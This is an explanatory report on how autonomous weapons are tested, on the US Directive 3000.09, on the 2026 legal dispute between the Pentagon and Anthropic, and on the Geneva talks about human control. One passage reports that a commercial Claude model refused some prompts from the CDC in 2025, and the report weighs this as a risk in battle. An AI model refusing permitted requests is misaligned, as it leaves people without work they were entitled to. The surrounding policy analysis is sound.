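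Taking the logarithm of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
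| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1 |

Three hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. An army that launched 10,000 such drones could still hit 100 wrong targets. The real number might be much lower, or even zero, but the trials would not establish that.

Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or more than eight years at ten a day. Germany plans to buy tens of thousands of attack drones, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), so a test that destroyed a drone each time could use up the whole purchase. Testers can save drones by flying them without warheads and recording what each one would have attacked, but this doesn't reduce the number of flights needed.

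A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. If engineers then fix the fault, the new version has no failure-free trials of its own, and the testers have to decide how many of the old ones still count.

The same arithmetic applies to the American figures. If the Marauder had passed all 140 of its scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2 percent. For the GARC's patrols off Iran, the calculation uses hours instead of trials. Even 450 hours without a serious failure would rule out only rates higher than about one failure every 150 hours. Central Command did not say how many failures there were.

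### Why the bound is weaker in war

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble the missions to come. Trials on the same day share the weather, the crew and often the target. In the extreme case, if all ten flights on each day succeed or fail together, 300 flights amount to 30 independent trials, and the bound goes back up to about 10 percent.

Changed terrain creates a similar problem. The bound covers only the conditions that testers sampled, and a snow-covered forest in Lithuania does not look like the flat country around Meppen. If 5 percent of missions take place in conditions missing from the trials, and the drone fails in a fifth of those, that alone adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate (0.05 × 0.2), as much as the bound from 300 trials without a failure.

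An enemy can make a drone fail more often by looking for the conditions that cause failures. A paint pattern that would confuse the software by chance on one mission in 10,000 can confuse it on most missions once the enemy discovers the pattern and paints every truck with it. Russian crews tried this with zebra stripes. After such a discovery, earlier test results may no longer predict how often the drone will fail, even if they were accurate.

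Swarms multiply the number of situations to test. If each of 20 drones can have a working or a jammed link, there are 2^20 combinations, or slightly more than a million. Two drones might also each leave a target to the other. A flight by 20 cooperating drones counts as one trial of the swarm, so 300 trials would take 6,000 drone flights.

A software update changes the weapon that was tested, so the force has to establish how much of the old evidence still applies. Engineers can run the new version on stored recordings from earlier trials and list every case in which it decides differently from the old one. They can then concentrate new flights on those cases and on the situations the update was supposed to improve. A change to a map display might need little more than this, but new recognition software could require repeating most of the original trials. Recordings can't show the full effect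 of a different decision, because a drone that turned left instead of right would have seen different things from then on. Frequent retraining, which Ukraine's drone makers rely on, and contracts that let a buyer swap one company's software for another's both make retesting a routine expense.

### Test evidence for a weapon review

Officers deciding whether to buy a drone mainly want to know how often it destroys its target, but legal reviewers deciding whether it could be used lawfully also have to know what happens when it doesn't. If a drone hits in 90 percent of attempts, in the other 10 percent it could crash harmlessly in a field or follow the wrong vehicle into a village. The published figures for Virtus and HX-2 do not distinguish between these kinds of failure.

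The evidence therefore has to start with a specific description of the intended use, including the targets, the surroundings, the duration and the operator's role. For a drone that attacks a target an operator has marked, the reviewer needs to know how often it loses the target or switches to another, and what it does when the link fails. The size of the area the warhead endangers matters for proportionality. Tests with ordinary soldiers should show whether they can recognize a target on the screen and cancel the attack in the time they have.

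A drone that searches for its own targets needs all of this and a reliable false-alarm rate, which testers must measure among realistic numbers of civilian vehicles. The reviewer should also see the number of trials behind each figure, the conditions not tested and the exact software version. A sentence such as "no wrong targets in 300 trials, all in daylight, none with jamming" is much more useful to a lawyer than "highly reliable".

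A favorable review covers only the use the reviewers considered. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the Navy unit that operates the GARC, told The Wall Street Journal that her unit had extended the boat's originally limited set of tasks to include escort and surveillance, according to Barrett. Moving a boat from surveillance to attack would be a larger change, and evidence that it steers safely would not show whether it picks targets lawfully.

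### Fielding early or testing first

The case for fielding early is strongest when the enemy changes quickly. A drone that spends three years in trials may enter service with defenses against the jammers of three years ago, and soldiers who needed it during those years will have fought without it. Hegseth takes this lesson from Ukraine, where he thinks adaptability has mattered more than any particular drone. Soldiers also find problems that engineers don't anticipate, which is why the Bundeswehr brought future users into its trials early. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters after the California accidents that the Navy would have to change how it uses the boats as it learns what they can and can't do.

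Early failures alone are therefore not a good argument against a program. Tests are meant to produce failures, and a company that never misses in a trial may be choosing easy trials. The California accidents would be a bad sign mainly if the Navy left the faults uncorrected, as happened with the Patriot system before 2003.

Militaries can learn from using a system only if somebody notices its mistakes. A crew notices when its boat stalls, but it may never learn that a drone 100 kilometers away hit a farmer's truck, particularly if the link was down and the log records a successful strike on a vehicle. Experience corrects the rarest and most serious errors most slowly. Those errors also harm people who had no say in the experiment, whereas the support boat's captain had at least agreed to take part in a trial.

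Large orders make it harder to act on bad results. When a factory builds a boat a day, each month's delay in finding a fault adds about 30 boats that need repair, and officials who have defended the purchase have a reason to call the fault minor. Germany's condition deals with this better than a promise to test thoroughly would, because the government keeps most of the money until the drones qualify. But the condition offers less protection if the tests are easy to pass, and the Bundeswehr is under pressure to equip the brigade in Lithuania on time.

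It seems reasonable to decide by function when a system can enter service. Systems used for navigation, patrols and flights in which an operator picks every target can enter service early in small numbers, with good logs and a physical way to stop the engine, because most of their failures are visible and people can contain them. Software that selects targets should pass realistic trials first, because its worst failures are hard to see and can't be undone. The German drones currently belong to the first group, since the Bundeswehr says they attack after a decision by the operator. If an update later let them search for targets on their own, the earlier version's successful trials would be weak evidence that they could do so safely.

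## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the 2026 dispute over it

Germany's parliament controls the country's attack drones by withholding most of their funding until they pass their tests. The United States relies more on an internal policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023. In 2026 President Trump ordered a new version during a dispute over whether companies that supply AI to the military may limit how it uses their software.

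### What the directive covers

The directive binds every part of the Department of Defense, including the armed services and the combatant commands. The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War. The directive does not bind the CIA, which is a separate agency. It is not a statute, so the department's leaders can revise it without a vote in Congress.

The rules cover crewed and uncrewed weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. They also cover semi-autonomous weapons, though these need fewer approvals. The 2023 version applies five principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. One is that the department should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

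The directive's exemptions are fairly broad. They include cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Mines are exempt even though they are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. The Navy's GARC boats are exempt on unarmed patrols, but the directive applies once someone mounts a weapon on them.

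The directive's exemption for systems that are not weapons may matter most, because it probably covers decision support systems such as Maven, which proposed targets in the war with Iran. Software that proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve could therefore face fewer checks than a single drone that selects its own targets.

### Design and testing

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the department turns into more specific duties. Trained operators must be able to tell what state the system is in, which actions it will take by itself and how to switch its functions on and off. According to Hawley, the Patriot tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown lacked this understanding. The relevant staff must also be able to audit the technology and its data sources.

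Tests must be realistic, with an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for unplanned behavior, such as drones in a swarm reacting to one another. The department counts human error, jamming and decoys among the causes of failure, so a developer cannot dismiss a bad result as the operator's or the enemy's fault. These duties apply to both fast-track and ordinary purchases.

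Software changes made after the first operational tests need their own tests to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. If a change adds a new operating state, such as a mode in which the weapon keeps searching after its link fails, the department's test director can require extra tests of that state. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

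The directive sets no numerical threshold for passing its tests. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the department aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" rather than to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach by never firing. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who review the evidence. For example, 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent, which reviewers might accept for one weapon but not for another.

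Much of this work belongs to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards for collecting data and approves the test plans of major programs. Hegseth cut the staff of the director's office by about half, but the director's duties under the 2023 directive stayed the same.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

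| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow for it |
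| Risk of failure | The design limits the time and area of engagements and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety features are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

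Formal development starts only once a design has matured, so engineers can build and test early prototypes without these officials' approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if the department still calls it a prototype.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the department does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode
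- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against very fast or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The defensive weapons on this list may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

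### A warship's gun and a drone that searches for tanks

A warship's close-in gun counts as an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode, but it does not need the senior review because a sailor can stop it and it defends a crewed ship against missiles. It still needs realistic tests, trained operators and a legal review. The Navy could also mount the gun on a deployed uncrewed boat, for the boat's own defense, without the senior review if someone elsewhere could watch the gun and stop it. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy planned for the gun to keep firing after the boat lost its link.

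The exemption makes sense because missile attacks happen so fast, but it would probably also cover Patriot in automatic mode, which killed the pilot of the F/A-18. A weapon that is allowed to attack only equipment can still kill people if it mistakes a piloted aircraft for a missile.

A drone that searches a set area for tanks would need the senior review even if an operator could watch its video and cancel each attack, because the drone is not defending anything. Before formal development, the officials would check that a commander can limit the search, that the drone breaks off or asks for instructions if it cannot finish within those limits, and that the design accounts for the buses and tractors it might encounter. Before fielding, they would want evidence that soldiers can use the controls properly and that the drone can cope with decoys and jamming.

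Their approval would cover the drone only as they had reviewed it. If the Army later loaded a profile for trucks, or moved the drone from open steppe to towns, the change could be large enough to fall outside the approval. The drone would then have to go through both reviews again. New algorithms or new enemy countermeasures can have the same effect. The directive does not define how large a change must be to require new reviews, so an army that retrained its recognition software as often as Ukraine's drone makers do would repeatedly have to decide whether the approval still applied.

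A drone with one setting for picking its own targets and another for leaving the choice to an operator is harder to classify. It needs the review if the department intends to use the first setting. If the department intends operators to select every target, an identical drone appears to count as semi-autonomous and skip the review. Commanders in the field must not use or modify that drone as an autonomous weapon without approval, but this safeguard depends on people following the order, because the drone need not be built to stop them from changing the setting.

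### No ban and no required human in the loop

US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people often believe it does. The department's flow chart for the senior review includes a path on which reviewers approve an autonomous weapon and the program moves to development or fielding.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that needs an operator to select its targets, so the confusion is understandable. A weapon outside that category can still be approved through a longer process, and the commander who sets its limits before launch may supply the required human judgment.

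The principle that the department should be able to deactivate a misbehaving system comes closer to requiring a human on the loop. A drone without a radio link might satisfy it with a timer that ends the search, although a timer cannot detect that something has gone wrong.

No US statute bans autonomous weapons as such, so if a company agrees to let the military use its software for any lawful purpose, the military can build that software into an autonomous weapon, subject to humanitarian law and to a directive that the department can change.

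### The demand for "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The facts of the dispute that followed appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The demand led to a conflict with Anthropic, a US company. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of data and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", a phrase the directive does not use. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic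 could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its models.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

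Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop working with it, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

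### The measures against Anthropic

On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it, even activity unrelated to defense.

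The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still suggesting targets as part of Maven. Anthropic's limits apparently allowed this because Maven proposes targets to people and does not fire. Anthropic and the government were therefore arguing about a narrower set of uses than the public might have assumed.

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He objected to the company's terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and one of its executives having questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports in the court record connect that episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*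 (2026). Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The department gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

On June 5, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. NSPM-11 set terms for every AI supplier, not just Anthropic.

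A White House memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable or degrade the system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year but must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days.

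It is unclear whether a contract limit like Anthropic's would break these terms. A supplier with no technical access to a system cannot switch it off, but it could sue over a use the contract forbids or refuse to provide the next version. An official could reasonably regard either as preventing use. The memorandum does not contain the words "any lawful use", though a supplier that accepted that term would have much less room to object.

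Trump also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year. The memorandum offers little guidance on what the update should contain. The department must adopt AI deliberately and keep it within the chain of command, and the update must fit the memorandum's general policies, which call for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A strict rule about radio links could meet that definition, and perhaps a looser rule that let people correct the software between missions could too. The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment.

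The 90 days ended on September 3. As of December 6, the department does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. Companies developing weapons for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command cannot yet tell whether the department will follow that advice.

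NSPM-11 could improve the evidence that reviewers see. In the memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon and intelligence leaders 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly, and challenges under it must be filed in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit).

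In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk under section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with the company.

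By then the government had largely abandoned the argument that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. According to the evidence, a Claude model stays fixed once the department has installed it, and the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin found no articulable basis for believing this, but stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

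In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the exclusion by a two-to-one vote on September 25, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to keep using old versions. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

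Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms, because the word appears in the law alongside others such as "sabotage". On the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

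Both rulings can stand, because they interpret different laws. Together they let the department keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but they do not let it enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

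Neither court decided whether Claude is fit to control a weapon or how much control people should keep over one.

### Whether a supplier may limit military use

The government's case rests first on elected authority. The armed forces answer to the president and Congress, whom voters elect, while Anthropic's executives are not elected. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the rules for using force would depend partly on which software a unit had bought. A commander using a tool built from several companies' models might not know whose conditions applied.

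The government is also worried about reliability in war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. For example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had indicated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer with a minute to respond to a missile could not wait for that call to be answered.

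A supplier's influence also extends beyond the contract. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to resolve the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. The department can test a model for unwanted refusals before using it, but passing every test would not rule out a rare refusal or a rare attack on the wrong target.

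These are good reasons for the military to avoid depending on a supplier whose terms it cannot accept, but weaker reasons to object to a limit that both sides know about before they sign. The department can plan around a known limit or buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere is harder if only one company's model is good enough, or if the department uses a model so widely that removing it takes six months. That may be partly why NSPM-11 calls for models from multiple suppliers.

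Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military operates. A model can write excellent intelligence summaries and still be unable to tell an army truck from one carrying refugees. The military should want to know if the model's maker has evidence that it is not ready to do this without supervision.

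This argument justifies a temporary limit better than a permanent one, since the limit should lapse once good tests show that a model is reliable enough. It is also a weaker argument for the limit on surveillance, because surveillance might worry people more if the software worked well. Anthropic also said that dropping its restrictions would contradict its values. The department can reply that values are for elected officials to weigh, and that Directive 3000.09 already makes the department responsible for deciding when a weapon is ready.

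The lack of a statute supports Anthropic's position. A promise of lawful use offers little protection where the law sets few limits, and the department can revise the directive or waive the senior review it requires without anyone else's consent. But a company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation because it covers only that company's products. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, according to a news article in the court record. If the department instead uses a rival's model that is less reliable and comes without the limit, Anthropic's refusal could make the resulting weapon more dangerous.

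Legislation would address much of both sides' arguments. Congress has the elected authority that the government invokes, and it could set limits that apply to every supplier.

### What a statute would change

The annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, is the obvious place for such a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 16, and the House of Representatives passed its own version on July 22. As of December 6, negotiators had not published a reconciled text. Neither version bound the Pentagon, and negotiators could still add, weaken or drop provisions on autonomous weapons.

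Even a statute that copied the directive almost word for word would make a considerable difference, because the department could no longer change the rules by itself. Congress could also decide who may grant a waiver and require notice of each one. A statute would also change what suppliers agree to when they sign an "any lawful use" contract. If Congress required a person to approve every target, for example, such a contract would no longer permit weapons that choose their own targets.

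That rule would be bad without exceptions, because it would outlaw the automatic guns that protect warships. Congress could borrow the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons, but it would also have to define when a person has selected a target. The current definitions are already unclear on this, as with the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would avoid these difficulties, but it would leave the department to decide what is appropriate, much as it does now.

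Putting the procedure into law and leaving the technical definitions to the directive might work better. The statute could require the two senior reviews, realistic tests, and a report to Congress whenever the department waives a review or substantially changes an approved weapon. The department could still update the definitions each year, as NSPM-11 requires, but it could not drop the reviews without telling Congress.

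## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Since 2014, countries have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva. In November 2026 a clear majority wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States did not, and the CCW cannot act if any party objects.

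### How the CCW works

The 1980 convention contains mostly general provisions. Its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A country that joins must accept at least two of them, and a new protocol binds only the countries that consent to it.

The parties decide by consensus, so Russia can block a protocol that it would be free not to join. It has reasons to block one, because a treaty that most countries accept can affect which weapons those countries sell, which operations they support and how their courts interpret older law. The veto also covers procedure. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the president of the 2025 annual meeting took the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and it ended after 31 minutes.

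Consensus has the advantage that the main military powers have agreed to whatever rules result. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the ban on blinding lasers that the CCW adopted in 1995, before any army used them widely. But the CCW has not adopted a new ban since. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's finding that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

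The talks on autonomous weapons began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Fourteen countries submitted a draft treaty in 2023, but the group did not adopt it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the draft as "Protocol VI". Later that year the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary guidelines work on the same document. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft in 2024, and the group revised it until September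 2026.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The group adopted its text by consensus at the end of a September 4 session that ran into the night. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the full definition.

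According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone built to destroy radars therefore counts if it can kill the radar's crew. A warship's automatic gun probably counts too, since it could shoot down a piloted aircraft. Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which the US directive uses as well. It means a group the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, not a category from which the system picks its own targets. A drone that searches for any tank is therefore inside the definition, but a drone flying at a tank the operator has marked appears to be outside it. The explanation does not settle how the definition applies if a chosen formation scatters before the drones arrive.

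Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" rather than "operating together". In den Bosch said that the two phrases mean much the same, but EJIL: Talk! doubts this. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find a target and the parts that attack it can change from one strike to the next. A country might have to conduct a weapon review of a radar or a data-analysis program because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. Such reviews might be welcome after the strike on the school in Minab, but if a person approves each target, the network probably falls outside the definition anyway.

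The text has two tiers, with prohibitions on some weapons and rules for the rest. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the main prohibition in the July draft covered the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC interprets existing law as already forbidding such uses.

For weapons that remain legal, the July draft listed ways of keeping them under control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the September session, describes them:

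- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements
- a responsible chain of command that can judge whether an attack is lawful
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission's limits
- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon

The adopted text still specifies how people exercise control, according to in den Bosch's summary at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood one of these provisions to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorized beforehand. On that reading, a drone could search for tanks without a radio link if a commander had set the limits at launch.

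The group removed the draft's references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The new text, according to in den Bosch, instead requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. That is a weaker basis for testing, because testers can estimate a failure rate from trials but would have trouble agreeing on when a weapon "can be understood".

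The document was hard to word because it might or might not become a treaty. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from September 3, in den Bosch explained that he had dropped a whole paragraph because some countries rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked making existing duties look optional. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

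### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The British campaign group Article 36, which took its name from the treaty provision on weapon reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group started from two situations it expected almost everyone to reject: a machine using force with no human control, and a person pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. It included the word "meaningful" because the person in the second situation is present but controls very little.

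Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out in 2016 what such control requires. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result, and the chance to act in time. Someone also has to be accountable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the decision to fire, but by this standard they would not have had such control, because the information on their screen was wrong and they had about a minute to question it.

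Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a philosophical version in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For a weapon, this becomes two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system's behavior responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
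2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking fails if a drone's target profile covers only the vehicle, because the drone can't respond to a tank crew's surrender, which is a decisive reason not to attack. Tracing fails if no one person understands both the drone's error rate and where the army will use it, as when only the engineer knows the error rate and the commander chooses the place without telling the engineer.

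Neither condition requires a radio link. A drone that has lost contact could satisfy both if it attacks only what its commander had good reason to attack, while one whose operator approves everything could fail both. This seems right, and it explains why the number of people in the loop is a poor measure of control. But the conditions are hard to turn into law because no weapon responds to every relevant reason, and an artillery shell responds to none after it is fired. A treaty would still need to define how much tracking is enough.

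The ICRC would restrict the weapons directly. Its working paper proposed two additions to the experts' text. One would ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people or that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The chair's draft still included this limit in December 2025, but it had been removed by the following July.

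The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. The proposed limit on objects deals with vehicles that soldiers borrow only briefly. The limits would have a military drawback, since an army could not send a drone to search for infantry or for the civilian vans that often carry an enemy's supplies.

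### Is the phrase vague, or does it add nothing?

The United States argued in 2025 that human control is a new term, that existing law does not require it and that countries interpret it differently. It proposed instead to spell out the core duties in existing law and the specific measures that help people meet them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

Supporters can reply that humanitarian law already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which armies apply every day. This answers the objection only partly, because armies can use decades of military manuals and court decisions to interpret those words. A list of limits, like the one in the July draft, answers it better. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise, but the United States has not asked other countries to accept it as law.

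Other countries think the phrase is redundant. Russia said at the September preparatory meeting that international law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each country to decide what form it takes. Türkiye said that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control.

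If a commander must already ensure that every strike is lawful, much of what supporters mean by control follows from existing law. But countries disagree about what that law requires, including whether an attack begins when someone launches a drone or when its sensor finds a match. Two armies with opposite practices can therefore both claim to comply, and a treaty could settle which of them is right. The ICRC's two proposals would also add new rules, because current law does not ban autonomous attacks on soldiers or on vans borrowed for military use. Much of the September text does repeat existing law, partly because the countries that call it redundant helped to remove what was new.

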